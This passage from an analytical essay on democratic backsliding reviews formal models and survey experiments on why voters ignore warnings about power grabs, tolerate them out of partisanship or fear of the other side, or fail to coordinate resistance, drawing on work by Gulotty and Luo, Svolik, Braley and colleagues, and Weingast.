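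Nalepa's own survey of Poles also suggests this. She found that people could be strongly committed to the rule of law and still approve of Law and Justice, particularly if they thought the court reforms were part of a delayed reckoning with communism. But she also found signs of the polarization that Svolik's explanation requires. And a survey of this kind can't show how many people backed the party because they believed its account of the judges, and how many believed the account because they already backed the party.

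### Warnings from a source that voters distrust

Voters heard warnings about the leader's intentions, so an account based on uncertainty has to explain why they were still unsure.

*When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer, 2026) describes a model by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo of the University of Chicago that offers an explanation. The incumbent chooses among three kinds of act. A clean act takes him a little trouble, but nobody could mistake it for a power grab. A subversive act weakens democracy, and he rarely gets the opportunity for one. The third kind does no real harm but looks suspicious. Luo's example is President Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore.

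Voters cannot observe any of this directly. They rely on an overseer, such as a newspaper or a prosecutor, who notices a suspicious or subversive act with probability *q*, investigates it, and decides whether to criticize the leader. An honest overseer tries to criticize only subversion, while a malicious one criticizes anything she finds.

Gulotty and Luo show that a leader can get away with subversion in two ways. In backsliding by stealth, the overseer never notices the act, but voters would have removed the leader if the overseer had noticed it. In backsliding under an excuse, the overseer notices the act and criticizes it, but voters attribute the criticism to malice.

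The first case is a country where voters remove any leader the overseer criticizes. Holding office is worth 1 to the leader, and successful subversion is worth an extra *b*. If he behaves cleanly, he gets 1, ignoring the small effort that takes. If he subverts, he gets 1 + *b* when nobody notices, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, and nothing when the overseer catches him. Subversion therefore tempts him only if (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*) is at least 1, so he is deterred when *q* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*). If unchecked power is worth as much to him as the office itself (*b* = 1), the overseer must catch more than half of all subversive acts to deter him. If it is worth three times as much, she must catch more than three quarters.

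In such a country, even a leader with no opportunity to subvert takes the trouble to act cleanly, since any criticism would end his career. Any leader the overseer catches is therefore guilty. Voters don't need to know whether the overseer is honest, because even a malicious one has no innocent leader to accuse. Leaders may still subvert in secret, but better investigators reduce that risk.

In a second hypothetical country, voters ignore criticism. The leader has no reason to avoid suspicious acts, so he commits them freely, and he subverts democracy whenever he can. The overseer sees both harmless and harmful acts and has only imperfect evidence to tell them apart.

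Suppose that one act in ten is subversive, and that an honest overseer criticizes 80 percent of subversive acts and 5 percent of innocent ones. Suppose too that voters like the leader's policies and will remove him only if they put the chance that he has subverted democracy above 0.3. Of 1,000 acts she reviews, the overseer criticizes 80 of the 100 subversive ones and 45 of the 900 innocent ones. If voters are sure she is honest, her criticism raises their estimate of the chance of subversion from 0.1 to 80/125, or 0.64, and they remove the leader.

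Next, suppose voters think there is a one-in-five chance that the overseer is malicious. Of the 1,000 acts, a malicious overseer reviews 200 and criticizes them all, 20 subversive and 180 innocent. The honest overseer criticizes 64 subversive acts and 36 innocent ones among the other 800. That makes 300 criticisms, of which only 84 concern subversive acts. A criticism therefore raises the voters' belief that an act is subversive to only 0.28, so they keep the leader. Ignoring the warning is reasonable, because two thirds of all criticisms come from a malicious overseer.

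In the example, the warning works if voters put the chance that the accuser is malicious at 15 percent and fails at 20 percent. A leader who cannot refute an accusation may therefore survive it by making people a little more suspicious of the accuser.

An honest overseer might hope to win voters back by criticizing only when she has very strong evidence. Gulotty and Luo find that this works only up to a point, because stricter standards have two opposing effects. They make an honest overseer's criticism more convincing (the caution effect), but they also make it rarer, so any criticism voters hear is more likely to have come from a malicious overseer (the fake news effect). The table applies both effects to the example, where one act in ten is subversive and the overseer has a one-in-five chance of being malicious.

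| Honest overseer's standard | Subversive acts criticized | Innocent acts criticized | Belief in subversion if she is surely honest | Belief in subversion if she may be malicious | Chance that a critic is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

When voters are sure the overseer is honest, each tightening of her standard makes her more persuasive. When they suspect malice, the moderate standard does best of the three, but even it does not reach 0.3. A newspaper accused of bias can become less believed if it responds by checking its stories more carefully and publishing fewer of them.

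The trusting country and the distrustful one could have the same laws, newspapers and voters. But leaders in the trusting country avoid acts that look like power grabs. This keeps criticism believable, which gives leaders a reason to go on avoiding such acts. Gulotty and Luo argue that this pattern is hard to restore once leaders break it.

They illustrate the model with well-known cases. Richard Nixon gambled on stealth when he tried to hide his part in the Watergate break-in. He and his allies attacked the press and the investigators, but in a Louis Harris survey of July 1973 only 17 percent of Americans agreed that the press was just out to get him. Thaksin Shinawatra, who won Thailand's 2001 election, relied on an excuse. When the national anti-corruption commission found that he had failed to declare assets, he called this an honest mistake and his lawyers said the commission was biased.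 The Constitutional Court acquitted him by 8 votes to 7. In Venezuela, supporters of Hugo Chávez answered warnings about him in 1998 by saying that the media were a front for the opposition. They had some grounds for this, because an opposition advertisement had used a faked recording of him making a violent speech.

These cases illustrate the two patterns but do not test the model. Watergate investigators eventually had tape recordings from the president's own office, so Americans may have believed the accusations because the evidence was unusually good. The Venezuelan recording also exposes a weak assumption in Gulotty and Luo's theory, that a malicious overseer can exaggerate a suspicious act but can't invent one. If she can invent one, avoiding suspicious acts no longer protects an innocent leader, and voters in the trusting country would have reason to become distrustful.

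The model does describe the arguments leaders used, such as the Hungarian minister's complaint of a witch hunt over the media law. In Poland the distrusted overseer was a foreign court, the European Union's Court of Justice. According to ruleoflaw.pl's *Poles agree*, 54 percent of Poles thought the court was entitled to stop the judicial reforms if they broke EU rules, and 41 percent thought it was not. Among Law and Justice voters, 77 percent said the court had no such power, while 73 percent of those who would not vote for the party said it did. The question was about the court's authority, though, and a person can believe a court's findings while denying its right to interfere.

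*Enforcing the Rule of Law in the EU* (Stiansen, Naurin and colleagues, 2023) found that the EU's action against Poland neither turned Poles against their government's anti-democratic practices nor rallied them behind the government. Gulotty and Luo's model would predict this, since voters who ignore an overseer don't react to her. But voters who understood the warning and did not care would have behaved the same way.

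### When the opposition sounds the alarm

Opposition politicians are usually the loudest in warning of a power grab, but they may take office if people believe them. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues summarize, voters can't see whether the incumbent has tried to subvert democracy. The opposition gets some imperfect evidence and then decides whether to call for protests. Voters are more willing to respond if they think the opposition calls only when it has evidence and that the evidence is good, and less willing if they share the incumbent's politics.

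In Miller's model, democracy is stable only if both sides have a reasonable chance of winning an ordinary election. An incumbent who expects to lose gains nothing by playing fair. If the incumbent is almost certain to win, the opposition's main hope is to convince voters that he is grabbing power, so it raises too many alarms. He will then face accusations whatever he does, and he may as well try the power grab. Power grabs can also become more common when voters mobilize more readily, because the opposition then has more to gain from a false alarm.

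Venezuela's opposition alleged fraud in 2004, and this may have hurt it in 2013, when it disputed a very close presidential election and the government could remind people of the earlier allegation.

False alarms can also make honest leaders worse at their jobs. In *Propaganda, Alternative Media, and Accountability in Fragile Democracies*, Li, Raiha and Shotts consider a country where an aspiring autocrat may control the mainstream media, and where voters can turn to an independent outlet that is either truthful or malicious. If voters think the outlet is very probably malicious, they ignore it and judge leaders only by the mainstream media. An autocrat who controls those media then wins re-election with propaganda about his achievements.

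Things can also go wrong when the independent outlet is reliable enough for voters to listen to. Suppose that hard work on policy raises a competent leader's chance of re-election from 50 percent to 80 percent when voters go by an honest mainstream press. If voters also remove anyone the independent outlet accuses, and there is an even chance that the outlet is malicious and will accuse her whatever she does, her work improves her chances by only 15 points. If she needs a gain of at least 20 points to make the effort worthwhile, she will stop making it. Voters in this position have to choose between protecting themselves against autocrats and rewarding good government.

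Li and colleagues treat the media as a fixed source that is either truthful or not. In their model, Gulotty and Luo let the honest overseer adjust her standard of evidence, and they show that the problem remains even when she does.

In all these models, voters cannot see the act directly. In *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* (Jelnov and Senkov 2026), they can see it but don't know the reason for it. A government imposes emergency restrictions, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Viktor Orbán took the power to rule by decree. Only the politicians know whether the emergency calls for the restrictions, and only the leader knows whether he intends to give the powers back. The opposition can call a protest, which succeeds if citizens join.

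If the opposition protests only when it knows that the leader is a would-be dictator, citizens can join any protest with confidence, and the threat of protest is enough to make even a would-be dictator behave. But the opposition might instead be a radical party that protests against every restriction. Jelnov and Senkov have in mind groups like Austria's Freedom Party, whose supporters compared pandemic measures to a fascist dictatorship. In that case, citizens who think dictators are rare will assume that a protest comes from radicals and stay at home, so a would-be dictator can impose restrictions even when there is no emergency.

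The result reverses if citizens already think the leader is quite likely to be a dictator. They will then join any protest, whoever calls it, and a radical opposition that is sure to protest deters him from attempting a power grab. Indiscriminate alarm therefore does the most damage in established democracies, where people expect their leaders to be harmless. Hungary in 2010 was closer to that description than Venezuela in 1999, because Chávez had led a failed coup in 1992.

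Even people who agree that a leader is dangerous may disagree about how dangerous. Somer and McCoy (2026) observe in *Alarm or Caution?* that defenders of democracy often split over how they perceive the threat and how urgently to respond. This split also makes it harder for the public to judge the threat, since voters hear some of the leader's critics say that democracy is ending and others say that it is not.

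### People see what suits them

Real voters weigh evidence less impartially than the voters in the models discussed so far. In *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?*, Mazepus (2026) showed 1,040 Polish citizens four proposed reforms, each with a plausible justification. One changed how judges are appointed, one removed the presidential term limit, one set new rules for registering protests, and the fourth only moved the deadline for income-tax returns. Mazepus randomly told respondents that the proposals came from the party they supported, a party they opposed, or no party in particular.

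Respondents on both the government and opposition sides judged the reformers' intentions to be more benign when the reform came from their own party and more malicious when it came from the other. The party label even affected what they thought of the tax deadline. The labels were assigned at random and the reforms were otherwise the same, so differences in knowledge of a reform's content cannot explain why the groups disagreed about its purpose.

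Mazepus points out that this is not necessarily irrational, since a person has some reason to expect that her own party will not use new powers against her and that its rivals might. But an autocrat needs this kind of trust from his supporters until he can do without them. The experiment also gave some reason for optimism. Respondents were more suspicious of the three reforms that affected checks on power, such as a change to how judges are appointed, than of a change to the tax deadline, and they supported those reforms less, even after Mazepus took party support into account.

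In survey experiments published in 2023, Suthan Krishnarajan asked people in the United States and in 22 democracies around the world how democratic a politician's behaviour was, varying both the behaviour and the policy it served. Respondents tended to see behaviour that broke democratic rules as democratic when it served a policy they wanted, and behaviour that kept to the rules as undemocratic when it served a policy they disliked. Krishnarajan concludes that these differences in perception explain people's reactions better than any deliberate decision to put up with undemocratic behaviour.

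If he is right, many voters never face a choice between democracy and their favourite policies, because they have persuaded themselves that the two don't conflict. This is hard to confirm with a survey. A respondent who likes a politician's policy may call the politician democratic because she believes it, or because she doesn't want to admit to an interviewer that she doesn't care whether he is. She would give the same answer either way, but in the second case she understands the power grab and accepts it.

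People also mean different things by democracy. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* reports a candidate-choice experiment in Poland in which respondents with weaker commitments to liberal norms were more tolerant of candidates who violated democratic standards. *Democracy I like* used an experiment in Germany and Poland to test reactions to attacks on different parts of democracy. Respondents punished attempts to undermine elections and liberal institutions more than attempts to undermine majority rule, and much of the variation between respondents came from how strongly they supported liberal democracy.

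Orbán's slogan "Democracy yes, liberalism no" was aimed at people who think democracy means that the majority gets its way. Such a person can know exactly what a court-packing law does and still not see it as an attack on democracy. More information about the law would not change her mind, because she disagrees with its critics about what democracy means.

Experts have some of the same trouble. V-Dem usually asks five to ten specialists about each country in each year. Little and Meng found that when these specialists answer the same question, the standard deviation of their scores averages 20 to 25 percent of the scale. On a question scored from 0 to 4, a typical answer would be nearly a full point from the average.

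This is a lot of disagreement among people whose job is to follow the country. But they disagree over scores, which depend partly on how strictly each expert marks, and V-Dem corrects for that statistically. Two specialists could give Hungary's courts a 3 and a 2 in 2009, then a 2 and a 1 in 2013, and agree completely that the courts had become less independent. So the figure shows that the state of a democracy is hard to measure, but it is weaker evidence that experts could not tell a power grab from an honest reform.

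### Whether this counts as a failure of detection

One way to tell stealth from an excuse is to imagine giving voters more facts about what the leader has done. Under stealth, this solves the problem because voters would have removed the leader if the overseer had noticed the act, so hiring more investigators makes a country safer. Under an excuse, more facts don't help. In the distrustful country, an overseer who notices every suspicious act instead of half of them will publish twice as many criticisms, and voters will ignore them all. In the closet-autocrat model, voters already know everything about the reform, so better reporting would help only if it revealed what the leader privately intended.

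Although that last possibility is the best reason to call these cases failures of detection, it is clearer to say that people detected the acts and failed to interpret them. A leaked memorandum in which Kaczyński or Orbán set out a plan to stay in power for good would have been new information, and it might have changed votes. But voters would still have had to believe the newspaper that printed it, and a leader who can dismiss a commission's findings can also call a document a forgery. The distinction between detection and interpretation matters a great deal in practice, because interpretation depends on trust in the people who issue the warning, and a country can't increase that trust simply by collecting more evidence.

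This explanation works best for the early years. It fits the American ambassador in Caracas and especially the Turkish liberals who campaigned for Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's 2010 referendum.

The closet-autocrat model becomes less convincing as the years pass. In the model, voters who oppose autocracy regret their choice once the leader shows what he is, and they would remove him if they still could. In 2014 Orbán announced that he was building an illiberal state. Fidesz won a larger share of the vote in 2018 than in 2014, and a larger share again in 2022. By then its allies controlled much of the press, so some of its voters may never have heard the case against it. But Orbán's announcement was public, and millions of people voted for him afterward.

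## Seeing a power grab and accepting it

Some of the people who voted for Orbán after 2014 may have known exactly what they were voting for. A voter can recognize that a leader is attacking democracy, dislike it, and still choose him because she wants something else more, such as less immigration, a bigger pension, or keeping the other party out. Where most voters are like her, better reporting and a more trusted press won't save the courts, because voters already know about the attack and aren't willing to vote against it.

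Milan Svolik has done the most to develop this explanation. His *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (2017) argues that voters could have voted out leaders like Chávez and Erdoğan without marching or risking arrest. Yet both men were popular, in countries where most people told pollsters they believed in democracy.

### What voters will put up with

Svolik published a formal version of his explanation in 2020. In a simple case, voters and candidates have positions on a line from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right. The incumbent's policy is at 0.25 and the challenger's is at −0.25. A voter's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from her position, as in the closet-autocrat model. The incumbent also manipulates the election by an amount *r*, where 0 is a fair contest and 1 a completely rigged one. If he wins, every voter loses a further *r*².

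A strong partisan at 0.5 loses about 0.06 under the incumbent's policy and 0.56 under the challenger's, so she gains 0.5 from the incumbent's policies. She will vote for him until *r*² reaches 0.5, and therefore tolerates manipulation of up to about 0.7. A centrist at 0.1 gains only 0.1 and tolerates manipulation of up to about 0.3. Both voters dislike cheating equally, but the partisan tolerates more of it because she would lose more by voting for the other side.

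The incumbent can use this to decide how much to cheat. Suppose he chooses manipulation of 0.25, which adds 25 points to his lead but drives away everyone who gains less than 0.0625 from his policies. If voters are spread evenly along the line, about 6 percent of the electorate switches to the challenger. Each switch cuts his lead by two votes, so he loses 12.5 points. He still ends up 12.5 points better off, and no other amount of cheating would gain him more.

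If half of the voters instead sit at the two ends of the line, a quarter at each end, there are only half as many people near the centre, so the leader loses half as many votes for the same amount of cheating. His best level of cheating doubles to 0.5, which puts him 25 points ahead. That is twice his gain in the first country, even though voters in the second care just as much about fair elections. Chávez openly favoured this kind of division. His strategy for the 2012 election called for a "repolarization" between "we, the patriots, and they, the traitors".

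The distance between the candidates' policies matters as well. If both offered the same policies, voters would give up nothing by switching, and an incumbent who cheated at all would lose every vote. This is why Svolik, in Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), an interview shortly before Hungary's 2026 election, drew attention to Orbán's main rival, Péter Magyar. Magyar is a conservative who left Fidesz, and he offered voters similar policies with less corruption and more democracy. Voters had no such choice in 2010. A few years earlier, the Socialist leadership had admitted in a leaked recording to lying to the public, so a Hungarian who put honesty first could still have voted for Orbán.

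Grillo and colleagues summarize a model by Luo and Adam Przeworski in which voters care only about policy, not democracy in itself. These voters value elections because they may want to replace the leader with someone better. If the leader is popular and good challengers are rare, they let him make himself harder to remove because they don't expect to want to remove him. An unpopular leader, by contrast, subverts democracy because he would lose a fair election.

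### How many voters punish their own side

More than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government, but they give nothing up by saying so. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, studied voters' choices instead. In August and September 2018, they surveyed 1,691 American voters, presented each with 16 contests between two candidates for a state legislature, and collected 21,604 choices.

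Graham and Svolik assigned each candidate's age, race, profession, party and policies at random. In seven of the contests, one candidate also held a position that violated a democratic principle. He might say that a governor from his party should prosecute journalists who accused the governor of misconduct, or ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that respondents had to judge these positions for themselves. They described a plan to close polling stations in the other party's areas, for example, without calling it voter suppression.

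On average, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. But that average includes contests between two candidates of the same party and contests with little difference in policy. When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither held an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their own party's candidate held an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent still chose him, so he lost 13.1 percent of his supporters. A majority of strong partisans stayed loyal, and only independents who leaned towards a party left in large enough numbers to defeat him.

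Respondents punished the other party's candidates much more harshly. Among those who would otherwise have crossed party lines to vote for a candidate, about a third abandoned him when he held an undemocratic position. Part of that gap would exist even without bias, because people willing to cross party lines are usually less attached to either candidate. Graham and Svolik therefore estimated the bias separately, and found that voters gave about half as much weight to a violation when their own party's candidate committed it. If the strong partisan in the earlier example discounts *r*² by half, she tolerates manipulation of almost 1 instead of 0.7, which means she would accept her own party fixing an election almost completely.

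The study's most widely quoted figure, a penalty of 3.5 percent of the vote, is also its least certain. The penalty fell to that level when Graham and Svolik kept only the contests that most resembled real ones, in which the parties' candidates differed on policy in the usual direction. Few contests met these conditions, and the confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5. The data are therefore compatible with no punishment and with punishment almost as large as the overall average. If the 3.5 percent estimate is right, a violation would change the result only where the winner's margin was below about 7 points, and only 5 percent of seats in the US House of Representatives were that close in 2016.

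Graham and Svolik also used a real election as a natural experiment. On the night before Montana's special election for a House seat in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a *Guardian* reporter who had been asking him about health care. Officials had already received more than nine in ten of the postal votes, so those voters could not react to the news, but in-person voters could. In the 87 precincts that counted the two groups separately, Gianforte lost about 3.6 points among in-person voters, mostly in politically moderate precincts. He won the election by six points. Because these were real votes, the result is more persuasive than a survey. It shows how little partisans punish bad conduct, but assaulting a reporter doesn't help a politician stay in office, so applying the result to power grabs is an inference.

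### Voters in other countries

Svolik first ran this kind of experiment in Venezuela, where voters had lived through an actual power grab. In his 2016 survey, some candidates proposed to keep the electoral commission and the Supreme Court as partisan as they were. These proposals drove away voters across up to half the ideological distance between Chávez and the opposition leader Henrique Capriles, which suggests that many people cared. But so few Venezuelans were in the middle that such a candidate's vote share fell by only about 20 percent. Most defectors were moderates, and they neither supported democracy more strongly nor understood it better than the partisans who stayed.

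By 2026 Svolik had run similar experiments in about 20 countries. He told Democracy Paradox that it was very hard to find a country where voters on average were indifferent to undemocratic behaviour, let alone rewarded it. Even respondents whose answers suggested an authoritarian personality usually punished it, though less than others did. This counts against the simplest explanation of Orbán's victories, that his voters wanted an autocrat.

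The countries differ more in which voters punish undemocratic candidates. In the American experiment, Democrats and Republicans were about equally forgiving of their own side. In seven European countries, from Sweden to Serbia, supporters of centrist, green and moderately left-wing parties were much more willing to put democracy first than supporters of far-right parties. Svolik and his co-authors checked whether far-right voters cared more about their main policies, and found that left-wing voters were just as committed to theirs. Far-right voters put less weight on democracy, whether the candidate attacked elections, courts or civil liberties. In Venezuela, however, left-wing voters put other goals ahead of democracy. The left held power there, so its voters were also the ones who had faced that choice in real politics.

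People's general attachment to democracy also seems to have done little to restrain Chávez. Christopher Claassen, a political scientist at Glasgow who has combined surveys from about 150 countries, reports in *Does the Public Respond to Threats to Democracy?* (Niskanen Center, 2022) that Venezuelans' support for democracy rose from average in the late 1990s to among the highest in the world by the late 2000s, while Chávez was dismantling it. Yet in 2009 a majority voted to abolish term limits. Claassen admits that the survey questions are crude, often asking little more than whether people prefer democracy to army rule, and a Chávez supporter could sincerely say yes while believing Venezuela was already a democracy.

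### Whether voters know what they are trading

Respondents in these experiments choose between hypothetical candidates in seconds, and their choices have no consequences. Svolik argues that this strengthens his case, because voting against a leader is one of the easiest ways to oppose him, and people who won't do it even in a survey are very unlikely to join a protest. But the experiments may understate resistance, since a respondent who picks a candidate for his tax policy doesn't lose a court or a newspaper, and might choose differently if she did. They may also overstate it, since real politicians make excuses for their violations and the experiments include none. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

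It is also uncertain whether respondents knew that they were giving up democracy. One to three weeks before the experiment, Graham and Svolik asked them to rate various practices, and the vast majority correctly identified the undemocratic ones. In later surveys, Svolik described each practice as something that had happened in another country, then about 15 minutes later offered respondents a candidate who proposed it. A respondent who called prosecuting journalists undemocratic and then voted for a candidate who proposed it apparently knew that she was giving up democracy. Svolik says that most respondents fall into this group, but he still calls the question open.

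The test can miss people who condemn an act abroad but justify it to themselves at home, and Krishnarajan's experiments on perception suggest that there are many of them. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives* reports similar evidence from a Canadian experiment about the 2022 truckers' convoy protest. Canadians generally thought their own party more democratic than its rivals, and reminding them of its undemocratic behaviour did not change their opinion. Svolik finds that people who do better on a test of what counts as democratic also punish violations more, so some of the tolerance he measures must come from people who don't see a violation.

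*Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment that avoids some of these problems because most versions of its instructions didn't mention presidents, legislatures or democracy. Subjects chose between two rules. Under one, a reform passes only if two decision-makers agree. Under the other, a single decision-maker decides alone but takes a payment from the subjects.

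Giving up the check is sometimes sensible. If the wrong policy costs a subject 10 and the reform has a 70 percent chance of being right, keeping the old policy costs her 7 on average and the reform costs 3, so it is worth paying 2 to give up the check. If the reform has only a 30 percent chance of being right, she would pay 2 for a policy that leaves her 4 worse off on average. Forteza and colleagues found that subjects gave up the check more often whenever the two decision-makers disagreed, even when the reform was probably harmful. They also did so when the second decision-maker was known to be unbiased and opposed the reform, which meant the reform was certainly wrong.

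The subjects had no party to be loyal to and no leader to admire, and the instructions explained the downside of accepting a power grab. Some of them seem to have cared more about getting something done than about whether it was the right thing. The researchers acknowledge that asking about deadlock in every round may have drawn attention to it, but presidents who want more power draw attention to it far more forcefully. Fujimori blamed deadlock when he closed Peru's Congress, and 71 percent of Peruvians polled approved.

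### Fear that the other side will do it first

A voter who accepts a power grab may also be trying to protect democracy, or at least herself. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and their co-authors (2023) argue in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* that people support subverting democracy partly because they expect their opponents to do it first. They call this the subversion dilemma, after the security dilemma in international relations, in which each country arms itself because it fears that the other will attack.

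Suppose that each party's supporters value the outcome at 4 if both sides respect the rules, 3 if only their own side breaks them, 1 if both sides do, and 0 if only the other side does. If they think the other side will break the rules with probability *p*, respecting the rules is worth 4(1 − *p*) and breaking them is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Respecting the rules is better when *p* is below one half. When *p* is above one half, they will help to end democracy even though it is the outcome they value most.

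Braley and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma in their account of the research, but the comparison isn't exact. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the rules whatever the other does, so reassurance would change nothing. In the example, each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so correcting a mistaken expectation can change its behavior.

Braley and colleagues asked 1,973 Americans about seven ways of breaking democratic norms. Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated the other side's willingness to break them, and those who feared this most were the most willing to break them themselves. That link held even after accounting for how much people disliked the other party. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* reports the same pattern among 2,200 Americans. Both parties' supporters valued democratic principles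 highly but badly underestimated how much the other side did.

A correlation can't show that fear causes the willingness, so the researchers tried to reduce the fear. In an experiment with 2,543 people, they asked one group seven questions about the other party's supporters and, after each answer, told them what those supporters had actually said. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who received the corrections rated their opponents' willingness to subvert democracy at 0.40, compared with 0.64 among people who did not. These ratings aren't probabilities, but in the example above a fall of that size would lead a voter to keep the rules instead of breaking them.

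People who received the corrections also became less willing to break democratic norms themselves and less likely to vote for hypothetical candidates who did. An earlier version of the paper, *The Subversion Dilemma*, claimed only that the corrections "may" affect voting. The result on attitudes has since held up in a much larger test. Stanford University's Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested 25 interventions, chosen from 252 entries, on 32,059 people, and the corrections reduced anti-democratic attitudes the most.

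An experiment that increased fear suggests the same. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) describes a study in which Americans were more supportive of policies that erode democratic norms when their own party held power. The difference was more than twice as large among people whom the researchers had first asked to list ways the other party threatened them.

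Partisans who accept a power grab because they fear the other side already prefer democratic rules and only need to learn that their opponents do too, whereas those who trade elections for tax cuts have to change their priorities before they will defend democracy. The correction works best if both sides hear it and each knows that the other has heard it, since Republicans have more reason to restrain their own leaders if they expect Democrats to do the same. But people resist the correction. Some Democrats told the researchers that it made no sense to reassure Republicans when Republicans were the ones breaking the rules, and one participant complained to the university's ethics board that the study was spreading Republican propaganda.

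Correcting people's fears also works only if those fears are exaggerated. Chávez's supporters feared that his opponents would remove him by force, and officers had tried to in 2002, so accurate information would not have reassured them much. In Turkey, Erdoğan's supporters were right to fear part of the army in 2016, but the main opposition parties had condemned the coup attempt. A correction could truthfully have distinguished the soldiers from the politicians, though Erdoğan had strong reasons to blur the difference.

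Some citizens may accept a power grab because they dislike the fight over it more than the power grab itself. Topaz models a population in which some people defend institutions, some disrupt them, and others spare the disrupters while penalizing anyone who confronts them. Defenders beat disrupters in a direct contest, but disruption can persist because the third group's penalties weaken the defenders. There is separate evidence that voters punish norm-breaking only weakly and that violent or highly disruptive protest reduces support for the protesters' own side, but nobody has tested whether the same people react in both ways.

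### Unwilling, or unable to act together

Some citizens don't protest a power grab because they care more about their pensions than about the courts, while others would protest if they thought enough people would join them. Surveys that ask people directly whether they disapprove can't always distinguish the two groups. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of American attitudes, found that people in both parties overwhelmingly reject violations of democratic norms, and concluded that politicians don't need public support to commit them. That might mean the public can't organize its disapproval. It might equally mean that people who disapprove in a survey wouldn't give anything up to act on it, which is Svolik's objection to such questions.

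A secret ballot better separates people who accept a power grab from those who oppose it but fear acting alone, because a voter takes no risk and doesn't have to wait for others to act. That fear doesn't explain why Venezuelans voted in 2009 to end term limits. Elections are a less clear test than referendums, since opponents who agree that a leader must go can still split their votes among several parties. Both become less informative once the government controls the media and the count.

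Researchers can also look for hidden opposition with a list experiment. They show one group a list of politicians and ask each person how many of them, but not which ones, he or she supports. A second group sees the same list with the leader's name added. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share who support the leader, and no respondent has to reveal an individual opinion. Svolik cites list experiments that put support for Vladimir Putin at around 80 percent in early 2015, close to his public approval ratings. If Russians had been staying quiet mainly because each thought they were alone, the list-experiment figure should have been far lower than the public one.

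The most direct test would change one thing at a time. Telling people how many of their neighbours object to a power grab should mobilize those who would protest if others did, but not those who are unwilling to protest at all. Offering a democratic challenger whose policies are close to the leader's should win over people who accepted the power grab because they preferred his policies, but it would not change the behaviour of citizens who already vote against him and are afraid to strike.

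The answer may well differ between groups within one country. Policy, loyalty and fear of the other side can explain why many Turks voted in 2017 to give Erdoğan full executive power, but not why the more than 23 million who voted no did not stop him.

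## Acting together: why citizens who all object may still do nothing

After Turkey's 2017 referendum, everyone who had voted against the new presidency could read in the newspapers that millions of others had done the same. If a tenth of them had gone on strike, more than two million people would have stopped work. But a striker can lose her job, and what she gains depends on how many others strike too. She may know that millions agree with her but not whether any of them will strike.

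The best-known model of this problem is in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997). Weingast argues that a democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their power. They will if they expect citizens to act together against anyone who oversteps. But citizens' interests differ, so a ruler can hurt some of them and reward others.

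### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups' rights, violate both, or violate one group's rights and share some of what he takes with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group that challenges loses 1 unit of payoff whether or not the challenge works, and it works only if both groups join.

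The table gives the payoffs as printed in Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). Each cell lists the ruler's payoff, then A's, then B's.

| What the ruler does | Neither group challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Violates A's rights and pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
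| Violates B's rights and pays A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Violates both groups' rights | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

A violation takes 6 from its victim, but half of that is lost, so the ruler collects only 3. If he attacks one group, he gives 1 of the 3 to the other group and keeps 2.

When the ruler violates both groups' rights, a group that does not challenge gets 2 and a group that challenges alone gets 1. If both challenge, each gets 7. The groups face a pure coordination problem with two equilibria: both challenge, or neither does. The problem is not very hard, because a group that challenges gains 5 if the other joins and loses only 1 if it does not. A group should therefore challenge if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above one in six.

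The outcome is different when the ruler attacks only A. Group B then gets 9 by doing nothing, 8 by challenging alone and 7 by challenging alongside A, so doing nothing is best for B whatever A does. A can work this out, so it doesn't challenge either, because it would fail alone. The ruler ends up with 8, more than the 6 he gets by respecting everyone, and he survives because he has won B's acquiescence with a single point. Neither better information nor a public meeting would help A, since B understands the situation and prefers it.

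If the game is played once, it has three equilibria in which nobody acts at random. In one, the ruler violates both groups' rights and neither resists. In the other two, he violates one group's rights with the other's support. Respecting both groups' rights is not an equilibrium, even though it gives the three players a total payoff of 22, compared with 19 when he violates one group's rights and 16 when he violates both groups'. If the groups were certain to unite against a violation of both groups' rights, the ruler would violate only one group's.

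Weingast solves this problem by having rulers and citizens interact repeatedly. Each group can challenge any violation, including one that benefits it, for as long as the other group does the same. If either ever fails to do so, cooperation ends, and from then on the ruler violates everyone's rights without resistance. If B takes the ruler's bribe, it gets 9 today and 2 in every later round, whereas helping A gets it 7 today and 8 in every later round. By helping, B gives up 2 now to gain 6 in each later round, which is worthwhile as long as B values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. The ruler expects this resistance and so leaves both groups alone from the start.

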